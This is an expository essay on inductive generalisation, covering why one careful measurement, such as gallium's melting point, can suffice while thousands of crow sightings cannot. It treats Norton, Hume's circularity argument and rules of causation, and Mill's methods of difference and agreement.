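# How many cases a generalisation needs, and how that depends on knowing the circumstances

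## When one case is enough and when thousands are not

An inductive generalisation is a conclusion about all or most members of a class, drawn from the members someone has observed. The number of observations people need before they trust one varies enormously. A chemist who has carefully measured the melting point of one pure sample of an element will usually take the figure to hold for every pure sample. A birdwatcher who has seen ten thousand crows, all black, has much weaker grounds for concluding that every crow is black, and one well-attested grey crow would refute that conclusion. The nineteenth-century English philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that whoever could explain this difference would have solved the problem of induction.

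The simplest account of generalising is enumerative induction, which relies only on the number of agreeing cases: some A are B, so all A are B. Norton (2002), in *A Survey of Inductive Generalization*, uses two examples to show that this account is incomplete. In the first, somebody examines one uncharged fluorine atom, finds nine electrons, and infers that all uncharged fluorine atoms have nine. In the second, somebody counts nine planets in our solar system (as astronomers did when Norton wrote) and infers that every solar system has nine. Both arguments have the same form and rest on a single case, yet physicists would be confident in the conclusion about fluorine and have almost no confidence in the one about planets.

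The difference lies in background knowledge, meaning what people already believe about the class and its causes before they see the new case. Physicists know that an uncharged atom has as many electrons as its atomic number, and that all atoms of an element share that number, but they know of nothing that fixes how many planets a star has. Norton concludes that enumerative induction is incomplete, in that nobody can tell from its form whether a given instance is strong or nearly worthless.

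### What stands behind a melting point

A single figure can rest on a lot of background knowledge, as the density of gallium shows. *About a New Metal, Gallium*, published by Lecoq de Boisbaudran in 1877, describes the metal he had discovered two years earlier. He extracted 0.65 grams of it from about 435 kilograms of raw material, joined his samples into one piece, and measured its density twice, getting 5.90 and 5.97 times the density of water. He said the mean confirmed Mendeleev's prediction for the element, made before its discovery. That conclusion makes sense only if one small piece can represent all gallium.

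Later measurements of the melting point support that kind of confidence. In the National Bureau of Standards' *Gallium Melting-point Standard* (1977), the physicist B. W. Mangum collected nine values reported for the melting or freezing point since 1921. The lowest and highest differ by less than three hundredths of a degree. The oldest value is the lowest, and impurity is a likely reason, since the Bureau's experiments showed that the melting point rose slightly as the metal got purer.

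Strouse (2004), in *Standard Reference Material 1751*, describes how the Bureau's successor certified a 30-kilogram lot of gallium as a temperature standard. The laboratory took metal from 15 randomly chosen bottles out of 150, filled three test cells with it, and compared each with a reference cell. None differed from the reference by more than a hundred-thousandth of a degree. On that basis the laboratory assigned the whole lot a melting point of 29.7646 °C, with an uncertainty of seven hundred-thousandths of a degree. (The 1977 values lie slightly higher because they belong to an older temperature scale.)

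Three cells is a tiny number for such a precise claim, but Strouse could also list what would shift the result, and by how much. One atmosphere of pressure lowers the melting point by about two thousandths of a degree, and each metre of depth in the metal lowers it by a little over one thousandth. The impurities in this lot, 44 parts per billion, should shift it by about a hundred-thousandth of a degree. Relevant circumstances are conditions like these, whose presence, absence or amount changes the result. The laboratory measured them, controlled them or corrected for them, so repeating the measurement served mainly to catch a contaminated cell or a faulty thermometer, not to establish that gallium in general has a melting point.

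In Norton's fluorine example, a single atom is enough to support a generalisation. So we can't explain why one piece of metal is enough for the chemist simply by counting each of its many atoms as a case.

### The next case, most cases, all cases

The number of cases a generalisation needs also depends on how much it claims. "The next crow will be black", "most crows are black" and "all crows are black" are different conclusions, and the same evidence can support one well and another hardly at all.

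Suppose that one crow in a hundred is grey. The claim that all crows are black is then false, but most crows are black, and a prediction that the next one will be black is right 99 times in 100. Somebody who inspects 100 crows at random has about a 37 per cent chance of seeing only black ones. With 300 crows that chance drops to about 5 per cent, so a few hundred sightings, all of black crows, are good evidence that exceptions are rarer than one in a hundred. If only one crow in 100,000 is grey, the same assurance takes about 300,000 sightings. A modest random sample can therefore support a claim about most members of a large class, but establishing a claim about all of them by counting requires inspecting every member.

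The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, whom Norton quotes, argued that a survey of only some particulars may miss a contrary one, and that surveying all of them is impossible. The chemist avoids this dilemma by relying on the belief that pure samples of an element do not differ in melting point under the same conditions. The belief that crows do not differ in colour is much less secure.

Norton notes that a minority of logicians defined induction as an inference to the next instance. This claims far less than an inference to all instances, but it can still fail because conditions may be different when and where the next case occurs. Bertrand Russell illustrated this in 1912 with a chicken that expects food whenever it sees the farmer. Each feeding confirms the expectation until the day the farmer wrings its neck, so the chicken would be wrong that day even if it had predicted only the next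 feeding.

### Too few cases, and cases from the wrong conditions

A generalisation can go wrong in two ways, and only one of them depends much on the number of cases. The studied population is the set of cases that supplied the evidence, and the target population is the set to which somebody applies the conclusion.

A commuter who starts a new job in June wants to know how long the drive will take. Summer journeys average 25 minutes, and individual ones typically differ from that by about four minutes. After four trips, her average could easily be off by two minutes just because of which days she happened to drive. This sampling error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of trips, so after 64 trips it is about half a minute.

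In September the schools reopen and the drive takes 35 minutes. Her forecast is off by ten minutes, and it would have been off by as much after a thousand summer trips. The larger sample has arguably made things worse, because she now trusts the figure to within half a minute and times her departure by it. She would have learned more about September from one drive on an ordinary school day than from another summer of timing.

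Many famous failures of induction came from extending a generalisation beyond the conditions in which people had tested it. Norton cites the story of the suction pump from the *Port-Royal Logic*, a textbook of 1662. Philosophers had concluded from many experiments that such a pump could raise water to any height, and then found that it fails above 32 or 33 feet. Another hundred trials at 20 feet would not have exposed the mistake. Europeans had seen only white swans for as long as they had kept records, until a Dutch navigator reported black ones in Western Australia in 1697. People who live at moderate latitudes see the sun rise every morning, but beyond the Arctic Circle it stays down for months in winter. In each case, the old observations still hold for the conditions in which people made them.

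One striking example in Norton's collection comes from twentieth-century physics. By the 1950s every known law of fundamental physics treated left and right alike, and physicists expected all of them to. Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang then found that the evidence for this symmetry, though massive, included no test of it for the weak force, which governs some kinds of radioactive decay. Chien-Shiung Wu's experiments on radioactive cobalt soon showed that the weak force does distinguish left from right.

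A well-known way to guard against unrepresentative conditions without knowing what they are is to draw cases at random from the target population. A commuter who timed her drive on randomly chosen days throughout the year would include school traffic in roughly the right proportion, even if she had never thought about schools. Pollsters rely on this, as did Strouse when he chose bottles at random from the lot. But the method works only where the investigator can reach the whole target population. Nobody can draw a random sample from next year, or from a country where no one has collected data. Readers also have to be able to trust that the cases were drawn at random. Norton's example is the advertisement in which three of four dentists recommend a toothpaste, which tells us very little about dentists in general because we don't know how the company picked those four.

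### Which cases count as similar

We often can't say how many similar cases we have, or can say only after deciding which circumstances matter. So far we have assumed that we could.

Suppose the commuter has now kept records for a year and wants a forecast for tomorrow, a wet Monday in term time. Her 200 trips averaged 30 minutes. The 40 on Mondays averaged 33, and the 50 on wet days averaged 36. Only six were on wet Mondays in term time, and those averaged 41. If she also takes into account tomorrow's roadworks on the bridge, no past trip matches. She could therefore count 200 relevant cases, 50, 40, six or none, depending on which circumstances she thinks matter.

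This is the reference class problem. We want to assign a probability to something that we can classify in several ways, and the probability can change with the classification (Hájek, *The reference class problem is your problem too*, 2007). People usually treat this as a difficulty for frequentism, the view that a probability is a relative frequency in some class of events. Hájek argues that the other main interpretations, including those on which a probability is a degree of belief or a physical disposition, face their own versions of the problem.

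Narrowing the class makes the cases more like tomorrow but leaves fewer of them, so sampling error grows. No rule about numbers alone can settle how far to narrow it. The commuter has to judge which circumstances matter, such as that rain slows traffic and the colour of her coat does not. Anyone who says "we have thousands of similar cases" has made the same kind of judgement, even if they did not notice.

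Strouse's gallium also belonged to many classes at once. It came from a French refiner in plastic bottles, and the laboratory froze it from the outside inwards with dry ice. He still knew which earlier measurements to compare it with. Earlier work had shown, for instance, that three different ways of freezing the metal changed its melting point by no more than the repeatability of the instruments, about a hundred-thousandth of a degree. The reference class problem still exists for gallium, but chemists have studied what affects its melting point enough that the remaining choices of class give practically the same answer.

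### Bacon's complaint and two claims

In the *New Organon* of 1620 (quoted here in the modernised wording of Early Modern Texts), Francis Bacon dismissed the mere listing of positive instances as "a childish affair". He objected that a single contrary instance could overturn its conclusions and that it usually relied on the few facts close to hand. He wanted induction to proceed by "appropriate rejections and exclusions", with the investigator using negative cases to rule things out before drawing any positive conclusion.

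Norton thinks that the contempt for enumerative induction is undeserved. People knew that salting preserves food long before they knew about the micro-organisms that salt destroys, and that green plants need light before they knew about photosynthesis. Physicists accept the charge of the electron because every reliable measurement gives the same value, though no deeper theory explains that value. These are good generalisations, and people reached them without understanding the causes.

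That matters for the usual explanation of why one case is sometimes enough, which combines two claims. The first is that our trust in a generalisation should depend on how well we know the relevant circumstances and whether they recur in the target population, and much less on how many cases we have. The second is that when a prediction fails, it fails because of some circumstance that the person making it did not know about.

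The salted food may still fit the claim about confidence, if knowing the relevant circumstances can include knowing that something makes no difference. Cooks who had salted many kinds of meat in many kinds of weather had learned, without any theory of decay, that the result did not depend much on either. On this reading the number of cases still matters, because many cases usually include varied conditions. But a thousand joints of the same meat salted in the same cellar would count for much less than a few dozen from different places and seasons. Random sampling is harder to reconcile with the claim, because it supports a generalisation when the investigator does not know which circumstances matter, so the claim needs at least an exception for it.

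The claim about failure is the more doubtful of the two as it stands. Some predictions fail through sampling error. Others fail even though there are no hidden conditions to discover. Norton repeats the logician William Stanley Jevons's example of the formula x² + x + 41, which gives a prime number for every whole number from 1 to 39 but gives 41 times 41 for 40. Physicists can't predict when a particular radioactive atom will decay, and on the standard understanding of quantum mechanics there is no further circumstance that would let them do so.

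The claim can also become true by definition, because after any failure somebody can say that an unknown circumstance must have been at work. To say something testable, they have to name the circumstance and show, apart from the failure itself, that it changes the result. For the suction pump, that circumstance is air pressure. It pushes the water up the pipe, so the maximum height should be lower on a mountain, where the pressure is lower, and it is.

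## Hume on single experiments and hidden causes, 1739–1777

The Scottish philosopher David Hume made versions of both the claim about confidence and the claim about failure roughly a century before Mill. They appear in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, which he began publishing in 1739, and again in the *Enquiry* of 1748, which he kept revising until his death in 1776. The edition with his last changes came out in 1777. Hume thought that one experiment, done carefully enough, could establish a cause, although he is better known for arguing that no reasoning can justify induction.

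### A hundred eggs and one egg

In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, the fourth section of the *Enquiry*, Hume asked why many cases should support a conclusion better than one. "Nothing so like as eggs", he wrote, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same just because they look alike. People rely on a result only after a long run of uniform trials. Hume could find no reasoning that draws a conclusion from a hundred instances but not from one, if the hundred are "nowise different" from the one.

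In geometry, a proof about one right-angled triangle holds for all of them, provided it uses nothing peculiar to that triangle, so checking a hundred more adds nothing. Hume argued that if our expectations about eggs came from reasoning of that sort, one egg would be enough to establish them.

An obvious reply is that the hundred eggs do differ, since they come from different hens on different feed and some are older than others. Somebody who has eaten a hundred good ones has learned that whatever varied among them did not usually spoil the taste. If she had known from the start that all hundred were alike in everything that affects taste, she would have learned almost nothing from the last 99. On this view, more cases help because we don't know how the cases differ, which fits the claim that confidence should depend on knowing the relevant circumstances.

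Hume's answer to such replies was that even if repeated trials reveal a connection between how an egg looks and the hidden qualities that give it its taste, we still need an argument to get from the eggs we have tried to the ones we haven't. He thought no such argument existed.

### The circularity argument

He reached that conclusion by dividing all reasoning into two kinds. Demonstrative reasoning, as in mathematics, proves things that nobody can deny without contradiction. It can't prove that the future will resemble the past, because we can suppose without contradiction that it won't. We can imagine, for example, something falling from the clouds that looks exactly like snow but tastes of salt or burns like fire.

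The other kind is reasoning about matters of fact, which relies on experience. We might argue that the future will resemble the past because it has done so until now. But this assumes that the past is a guide to the future, which is what we set out to show, so the argument is circular. Philosophers call this Hume's problem of induction. Hume thought we make such inferences anyway, out of custom or habit. After seeing two things together often enough, we expect one when we see the other.

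The circularity argument applies equally to the chemist's belief about gallium and the birdwatcher's belief about crows, so it can't explain why one is much more secure than the other. Someone who grants that the future will resemble the past still has to find out in which respects, since melting points stay the same from June to September but the commuter's journey time does not.

This ranking itself rests on experience, which taught us that samples of a metal vary less than journeys do. A sceptic could object to that, but the same objection applies to relying on experience for anything, and Hume thought that only "a fool or madman" would give that up. According to the *Introduction* (2007) to a modern edition of the *Enquiry*, he built a defence of disciplined science on this humble foundation. He also ranked inductions himself, later in *An enquiry concerning human understanding*, where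 he contrasted fire, which has always burned people, with rhubarb, a common purgative in his day, which did not always work.

### One experiment, done with care

In *Of the causes of belief*, a section of the *Treatise*, Hume wrote that we can learn a particular cause "merely by one experiment", in everyday life as well as in science, provided we first carefully remove every circumstance that has nothing to do with the result. This seems to conflict with his theory of habit, because he held that one instance can never create a habit.

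He reconciled this with his theory by saying that the experiment doesn't have to create a new habit. We have already met millions of cases in which like objects in like circumstances produced like effects, so we habitually expect this, and we apply that habit to the new result.

Suppose someone who has never seen baking soda react with vinegar mixes the two in a clean glass, and the mixture foams. She will expect it to foam tomorrow as well, even though she has seen it happen only once, because she has found all her life that things in kitchens behave the same way when she treats them the same way. If the glass had contained the remains of a drink, she would be less sure what caused the foam. Rinsing the glass and trying again would then teach her more than ten further trials in dirty glasses.

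In *Of the probability of causes*, Hume described how confidence would grow if it depended only on counting: the first instance would have little or no force, the second would add something, and the third a little more. But he thought that no adult is still in this position, because every adult already has the general expectation to draw on. He said that we hesitate to extend a single result because we have often seen such expectations fail, not because we have done too few experiments.

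Even a careful experiment can leave open how widely its conclusion applies. In *Of the Reason of Animals*, Hume imagined an anatomist proving that blood circulates in a frog or a fish. He thought this created a strong presumption that blood circulates in all animals. But he considered the inference weaker than expecting a new piece of iron to have weight, because animals resemble one another less closely than pieces of iron do. He was right to be cautious, since jellyfish and flatworms have no blood circulation, and even a flawless experiment on a frog could not have revealed that.

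Hume also wrote, elsewhere in the *Enquiry*, that nobody is entitled to form a general rule from one experiment, however accurate. He was probably thinking there of an observer with no wider experience to draw on, in which case the two statements are consistent.

A more serious weakness is that his principle is too general. If like objects in like circumstances always produce like effects, that is as true of solar systems as of fluorine atoms, so it can't explain why one case is enough for the atoms but not for the planets. We also need to know which likenesses matter. The woman with the vinegar, for example, has to know or guess that the shape of the glass makes no difference.

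### Rules for finding the circumstances that matter

In *Rules by which to judge of causes and effects*, Hume listed eight rules, several of which concern how much one case can show. The fourth is that the same cause always produces the same effect, so we can extend the result of one clear experiment to everything of the same kind without waiting for repetitions. The fifth is that when several different things have the same effect, we should look for a quality they share.

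The sixth rule covers the opposite situation, in which two similar things have different effects. The explanation must then lie in some respect in which they differ, an idea that Mill later developed into his method of difference. Hume inferred from this rule that when a result disappoints us, we must conclude that there was some difference in the causes.

The seventh rule deals with causes that vary in amount, and here Hume warned against relying on a few experiments. Reducing a pleasant warmth reduces the pleasure, but it doesn't follow that more heat will always bring more pleasure, because beyond a certain point it hurts. The philosophers who thought a suction pump could raise water to any height made this kind of mistake.

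Hume admitted that such rules are easy to invent and extremely difficult to apply. The investigator has to find out which circumstances of an experiment were essential by doing new experiments that leave some of them out, and those experiments need the same scrutiny. If ten circumstances might matter, changing them one at a time takes ten further trials. If they might also matter in combination, there are 1,024 combinations of presence and absence. So a single experiment is usually enough only when earlier researchers have already done much of this work, as they had for Strouse's gallium.

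Hume expected the work to be much harder in "moral" subjects, by which he meant human thought and conduct. These subjects involve more circumstances, and some of the feelings and opinions behind an action are so obscure that even careful observers miss them.

### The stopped clock

Hume thought causes were regular, so he had to explain why so many expectations fail. His example was a clock that has stopped. A peasant can say only that it often doesn't go right. An artisan knows that the spring or pendulum always acts on the wheels in the same way, so he looks for an obstruction, perhaps a grain of dust.

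Hume generalised from the clock by arguing that nature is full of parts too small or too far away for us to see, so an irregular result could come from one of them working against the usual cause. He claimed that further observation turns this possibility into a certainty, because people who look closely enough at a difference in effects always find a difference in causes. From several such cases, he said, philosophers conclude that every cause is perfectly reliable and only seems uncertain when something hidden opposes it.

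Hume repeated the passage almost word for word in *Of Liberty and Necessity*, the eighth section of the *Enquiry*, and added an example from medicine. A physician knows that the body is a very complicated machine and that much of what goes on inside it is beyond his understanding, so when a drug fails to have its usual effect, he does not conclude that the body obeys no laws.

Hume thought that when nobody can find a hidden cause, such as the grain of dust that stops a clock, we rely on counting past cases. Someone who has seen 19 of every 20 ships return to port will expect 19 of the next 20 to return, and will be fairly confident, though not certain, about any particular ship. Falkenstein, in *Early Modern Philosophy*, explains the same reasoning with a die throw. Factors such as the wind determine how the die lands, but since we can't identify them in practice, we reason as if one cause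 had six possible effects.

The number of cases matters much more here than in the careful experiment, because it makes up for knowledge we lack. But learning more about the circumstances can help more than adding cases. If a merchant learned that most of the lost ships had sailed in winter, he would do better to ask when the next ship is leaving than to watch another hundred voyages.

### People and governments

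Hume applied the same reasoning to people. In his examples, an obliging man gives a rude answer because he has toothache or hasn't had his dinner, and a dull man is suddenly full of energy because he has had some good luck. Those who know every detail of a person's character and situation can often explain behaviour that puzzles everybody else.

Hume also thought that some generalisations about people are as secure as any about physical objects. Anyone who leaves a purse of gold on the pavement at Charing Cross at noon, he said, might as well expect it to fly away like a feather as to find it there an hour later. A prisoner planning his escape would rather try to break through the stone and iron of his cell than try to persuade his gaoler. We can predict that the purse will be taken without knowing who will come along, because almost any passer-by would take it.

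Hume was more cautious about politics. In *Of Civil Liberty*, an essay first published in 1741, he suspected that the world was "still too young to fix many general truths in politics", because people had less than three thousand years of experience to draw on. He thought later events had refuted almost every maxim in Machiavelli's *The Prince*. Machiavelli had claimed, for instance, that a weak prince who relied on a single minister would lose his throne to him. Hume objected that ministers had governed on behalf of most of Europe's princes for nearly two centuries, and none had taken the throne.

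Hume's explanation was that Machiavelli had studied only the violent tyrannies of the ancient world and the small, disorderly states of Italy. Hume was objecting to the range of Machiavelli's cases more than to their number. Studying fifty more Italian principalities would not have taught Machiavelli how a minister behaves in a large, settled monarchy such as eighteenth-century France.

The essay's other main example is the ancient critic Longinus, who held that the arts and sciences can flourish only under free government. He relied on two cases, Greece and Rome, where learning had risen with liberty and declined when liberty was lost. These cases misled him, although they seem well chosen, since each compares the same people before and after the change. Hume pointed out that the arts later flourished in Rome under the popes, in Florence as the Medici took away its liberty, and above all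 in France, which had hardly ever been free.

Longinus could not isolate the effect of the Greeks' loss of freedom, because they also became part of a foreign empire and grew much richer at the same time. Nobody could rerun their history with only one of those changes. Hume thought the case for a link between commerce and freedom was stronger, because it rested on a longer list of trading cities, from Tyre and Athens to Amsterdam and Hamburg, but he noted that the growing trade of absolutist France cast doubt on it.

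Waiting might not solve the problem, because more centuries bring new conditions as well as more cases, and Hume expected further revolutions in human affairs. His forecasts about public debt illustrate the difficulty. He feared that debt would ruin free governments such as Britain's, and thought it much less dangerous to an absolute prince, who could refuse to pay. Within fifty years debt had helped to bring down the French monarchy, while Britain went on to borrow far more and survived.

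This caution seems to conflict with *Of Liberty and Necessity*, where he wrote that mankind are so much alike in all times and places that we learn nothing new about them from history. He could consistently have believed that human motives stay the same while their results depend on institutions. But he also said in the essay that nobody fully knows how far education or customs might change human nature, which is harder to reconcile with the *Enquiry*.

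### Is there always a grain of dust?

Hume's own principles do not support his view that observation had made the claim about hidden causes certain. In *Of knowledge* and the sections of the *Treatise* that follow it, he argued that nobody can prove that whatever begins to exist must have a cause, because we can imagine a thing beginning to exist without one. Our belief that everything has a cause must then come from experience. It is therefore an inductive generalisation, so by the circularity argument it has no proof, and a counterexample could refute it.

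It is hard to say what would count as a counterexample. Suppose a watchmaker opens a hundred stopped clocks and finds a fault in ninety. If he counts the ninety as evidence for hidden causes and concludes that he didn't look hard enough in the other ten, no result could count against his belief in hidden causes.

The clockmaker could test whether every stopped clock has a fault by measuring how often he misses one. Suppose he examines clocks that a colleague has secretly damaged, and misses one fault in ten. Then, if all hundred of his stopped clocks had faults, he should expect to leave about ten unexplained. If he missed only one in a hundred, ten would be far too many, and he would have to admit that his method overlooks some kind of fault or that some clocks stop for no reason. Hume did nothing like this. When he couldn't explain somebody's behaviour, he compared it to the weather, which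 people suppose to follow steady principles even though they can't easily discover them.

The claim works better as a rule of inquiry. An artisan who assumes there is a fault will look for one and often find it, and he can check his explanation by removing the dust and seeing whether the clock starts. A peasant who thinks clocks sometimes stop for no reason has no reason to open the case. The artisan's assumption can be worth making even if it is sometimes false, but it gives him no way to decide when to stop looking.

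When others use the claim, it protects determinism (the view that earlier conditions fix everything that happens) from any possible evidence, because they can always blame a failure on an unnamed circumstance. Psychologists still argue over a version of this move, in which researchers attribute a failed replication to hidden moderators, which are unidentified circumstances that change the size of an effect. Hume had good support for the claim in the cases of the dust and the toothache, which people can check for. He had much less support when he extended it to cases in which nobody had found a hidden cause.

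### Radioactive decay

Radioactive decay is the standard counterexample to the claim about failure. One atom of caesium-137 may decay within the next minute and another in two hundred years. By Hume's sixth rule, some difference between the atoms must explain this. But on the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, they are exactly alike, and the theory gives only the probability that each will decay in a given time. The peasant's answer therefore seems right for a single atom.

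Physicists have better reasons for thinking so than a failure to find the dust. In 1964 John Bell proved that if hidden local circumstances determined the results of certain measurements on pairs of separated particles, the agreement between those results could not exceed a fixed limit. ("Local" means that nothing done to one particle can instantly affect the other.) Experiments have repeatedly found agreement above that limit. The proof also assumes, among other things, that the hidden circumstances don't influence which measurements the experimenters choose, and it does not rule out hidden circumstances that are not local.

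Some interpretations of quantum mechanics are therefore deterministic. In the pilot-wave theory, which David Bohm developed in 1952, particles have exact positions that determine everything they do, so the two caesium atoms do differ. But on the usual version of the theory, nobody can ever know those positions well enough to improve on the ordinary probabilities, so nobody could find this difference the way Hume's artisan finds the grain of dust in a clock. In the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, every possible outcome occurs, each in its own branch of reality. This interpretation is also deterministic, but it involves no hidden difference between the atoms.

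These interpretations predict the same results as standard quantum mechanics for any experiment that physicists can now do, so physicists cannot yet tell from the evidence which is correct. Nobody has therefore shown that every failed prediction is due to an unknown circumstance. The objection is weaker for clocks, medicines and governments, where investigators often find the circumstance and quantum effects usually average out.

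The claim about confidence holds up well. Nobody can predict when one atom of caesium-137 will decay, but about half of any large sample will decay in about 30 years. Of a million atoms, the number left by then will typically be within about 500 of half a million. Physicists who have measured this rate in a few samples expect it in every other sample, because they have found that heat, pressure and chemical surroundings barely affect it.

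## Mill on why sciences need different numbers of cases, 1843–1872

Hume's rule that like causes have like effects leaves open which likenesses matter. In *A System of Logic*, Mill tried to explain how investigators find out, and why this takes many more cases in some subjects than in others. He published the book in 1843 and revised it until the eighth edition of 1872.

In the third chapter of Book III of *A System of Logic*, Mill asked why a single instance is "in some cases, sufficient for a complete induction", while in others "myriads of concurring instances" achieve so little. When a chemist announces a new substance and describes its properties, other chemists who trust his accuracy take the results to hold everywhere. If they wait for someone to repeat the experiment, they do so only because they doubt whether he did it properly. But he thought that all the black crows people had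 seen since the beginning of the world would not outweigh one reliable witness who reported catching a grey one in some little-explored region.

Mill thought that whatever is true in one case is true in all cases of a certain description, and that "the only difficulty is, to find what description". In chemistry, "pure sample of the same substance" is a good candidate. Nobody knew of a description of birds that guaranteed black feathers, and even "crow" might not guarantee them.

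Mill then made a harder comparison, between the beliefs that all swans are white and that all people have heads above their shoulders. Europeans had for centuries seen no exceptions to either. The first belief was wrong, but hardly anyone thinks explorers might still find people with heads below their shoulders, although the Roman naturalist Pliny had reported them. In the next chapter, Mill explained the difference by saying that animals vary more in colour than in the arrangement of their organs, and that we know this from experience. People can therefore use what they have learned about animals in general to judge how far to trust what they have seen of swans.

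### How two cases can settle a cause

Mill used capital letters for the circumstances before an event and small letters for what followed. Suppose A, B and C are present, and a, b and c follow. In another case, only B and C are present, and only b and c follow. The method of difference compares two such cases, which are alike in every relevant circumstance but one.

B and C were both present when *a* did not occur, so they cannot produce *a* by themselves. Mill assumed that every event has a cause, so something must have produced *a* when it did occur. The only other circumstance present then was A. A is therefore either the cause of *a* or, in Mill's words, "an indispensable portion of its cause".

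A chemist who adds a few drops of silver nitrate to salt water, for example, sees a white solid form. The clear salt water just before is the case without A. Nothing else of importance changed, so the silver nitrate must have contributed. It is only part of the cause, because silver nitrate leaves pure water clear. Ducheyne points out in *J.S. Mill's Canons of Induction* that Mill did not stress this limit enough. The method shows that A produces a when B and C are also present, but not what A does in other circumstances.

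Two cases are enough here even though many other mixtures also produce white solids. Those other causes were absent from the clear water and nobody added them, so they can't explain the white solid in this glass. Mill would repeat the experiment only to check for mistakes, much as Strouse did with his cells of gallium.

### When more cases help

Often nobody can add or remove a circumstance A at will. An investigator may then have to use the method of agreement, which looks for the one circumstance that all cases of an effect share. If A, B and C come before an effect a on one occasion, and A, D and E come before it on another, then A is the only common circumstance and looks like the cause.

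Mill thought this conclusion weak, because the same effect can have different causes on different occasions. He called this plurality of causes. C might have produced the effect *a* the first time and E the second, while A did nothing.

If two people have stomach pains, and all they have in common that week is that they ate oysters at the same restaurant, their illnesses may still have different causes. One may have caught a virus from her child, and the other may have undercooked some chicken. But if twenty people from different households fall ill and share only the oysters, anyone who thinks the oysters were harmless may need twenty separate explanations. The evidence that the oysters were the cause is stronger still if the customers who stayed well had nothing in common except not eating them. Mill called this combined comparison of the ill and the well the joint method of agreement and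 difference, and considered it the main resource of sciences that depend on observation.

Mill concluded that the mere number of cases matters only because the same effect can have different causes, which he called plurality of causes. Once investigators have ruled out mistakes and coincidence, further cases that differ only in ways already known to be unimportant add nothing. If twenty customers fell ill after eating a restaurant's oysters and drinking its tap water, one who fell ill after eating the oysters and drinking only bottled beer would be more informative than another twenty who had both the oysters and the water. The economist John Maynard Keynes later built this preference for varied cases into a theory of probability.

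The word "only" is too strong, though, because sampling error is another reason. The commuter timing her drive would need the extra trips even if she knew the cause of every delay.

### Why the crows fare badly

Mill returned to crows in chapter 22. A crow's blackness is a property found together with its other properties, and he called this kind of regularity a uniformity of coexistence. The blackness is not an event that follows when somebody adds a circumstance.

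By the law of causation, every event has a cause, so each candidate that investigators rule out brings them closer to it. Mill could find no such law for coexistences. Nothing guarantees that a property always accompanies some other property, so an investigator who has ruled out every candidate but one can't conclude that the last one is right. Investigators can therefore only count cases. Mill said that we believe all crows are black simply because we have met many black ones and none of another colour.

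Hooded crows, which have grey bodies and black heads and wings, live in Ireland and the north of Scotland, nearer to Mill than his example of grey crows suggests. Zoologists have disagreed about whether they are a separate species from the all-black carrion crow, so whether they refute the generalisation depends on which birds one counts as crows.

However, Mill's distinction does not easily explain why a chemist can generalise from a single sample. He also counted the properties that go together in a natural kind, such as an element, as coexistences. The density of gallium accompanies its other properties much as a crow's blackness accompanies its other properties. If coexistence made it hard to generalise about crows, a single sample of gallium should be just as weak as evidence.

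Because melting is an event, the method of difference can show that heat melted this piece of gallium. But extending the result to other pieces still requires the belief that samples of an element share a melting point, which has the same form as the belief that crows share a colour. The first belief is better supported because chemists have repeatedly found pure substances uniform in such properties, while naturalists have found many species in which colour varies. Mill had already given this answer for the swans and Pliny's headless men, and it explains the chemist and the crows better than his theory of coexistence does. Norton, who starts from Mill's question, later built a theory of induction on facts of this kind.

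### Turning "most" into "all"

Chapter 23 deals with approximate generalisations, which have the form "most A are B". Mill thought that investigators could sometimes make one exact by finding out what distinguishes the exceptions. For example, "most people with uncontrolled power misuse it" becomes "everyone with uncontrolled power misuses it, except people of unusual judgement and integrity", if those people are the exceptions.

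This is progress only if somebody can recognise the exceptional people in advance. If a historian calls a ruler upright because he governed well, no ruler could ever be a counterexample to the historian's rule.

Medicine provides a better example. Mill listed lime juice among the few remedies that direct trial had proved, while noting that even these sometimes fail. The British navy had prevented scurvy mainly with the juice of Mediterranean lemons, often called lime juice. In the 1860s it switched to West Indian limes. Scurvy then broke out on its Arctic expedition of 1875, among men who had drunk lime juice all winter.

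In 1918 researchers at the Lister Institute in London found in animal experiments that fresh lime juice gave only about a quarter as much protection against scurvy as fresh lemon juice, and that preserved lime juice gave hardly any. Chemists identified the active substance, vitamin C, in the early 1930s, and later trials showed that about ten milligrams a day prevents the disease. A rule about the amount of vitamin C could then replace "lime juice usually works" and explain both the successes and the failures. Thousands more healthy voyages with lemons would not have shown the navy that the kind of fruit mattered.

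### Causes that hide one another

Several causes can also contribute to one effect at the same time, and Mill considered this a greater difficulty than plurality. If one force pushes a body west and an equal force pushes it east, the body stays where it is. Someone who saw only the result might conclude that neither force was acting. Mill called this the composition of causes.

He therefore wanted scientists to state causal laws as tendencies. A tendency is the contribution a cause makes even where other causes mask or cancel its effect. A rising balloon still tends to fall, so it is no exception to the law of gravity. Mill argued that when a law seems to hold in 99 cases and fail in the hundredth, there are really two laws, and both may be acting in all hundred cases.

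This is a version of the claim that predictions fail because of unknown circumstances, and it could excuse almost any failure. In mechanics, Mill had a way to check. If somebody pulls upwards with a force of one ton on a three-ton weight, the weight doesn't move, but the force still has an effect that people can measure. A scale under the weight will read two tons, and a further pull of slightly more than two tons will lift it.

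Medicine rarely allows such a clear test. Mill asked how doctors could discover whether mercury helps to cure a given disease. Many patients recover without it, and many who take it don't recover, because many other things affect recovery. A doctor can't compare a patient before and after treatment, since the other causes keep acting in the meantime. Nor can he compare two patients alike in everything but the mercury. Mill doubted that two such patients had ever existed, and said nobody could recognise them if they did. Hospital statistics might show slightly more recoveries with mercury than without, but he thought this a poor guide to practice and almost worthless as theory.

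Mill underestimated how much could be learned here from large numbers of cases. In 1948 Britain's Medical Research Council reported a trial of the antibiotic streptomycin in 107 patients with tuberculosis of the lungs. Of these, 55 were randomly assigned to the drug and bed rest, and 52 to bed rest alone. Six months later, four patients in the streptomycin group and 14 in the other had died. No two patients were alike, but random assignment made it unlikely that their differences would favour one group so strongly. The trial in effect applied the method of difference to groups. It needed many patients because each one's recovery depended on many things besides the drug, a different reason for needing many cases than the plurality of causes.

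Mill's doubts about the theoretical value of such results are still partly justified. After five years, 32 of the 55 patients given the drug had died, against 35 of the 52 not given it, so most of the benefit had gone. In many patients the bacteria had become resistant to the drug. The comparison of deaths at six months could not have revealed this resistance, which doctors found by testing the bacteria.

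### Two nations and a tariff

Mill thought politics was harder still. In Book VI he asked whether history could show that tariffs make a country rich, as many politicians of his time claimed. The method of difference would need two nations alike in climate, people, habits and laws, one with a protective tariff and the other without. Mill said no such pair could exist even in principle, because a nation's laws have causes, so two nations that agreed in everything else would have the same tariff too.

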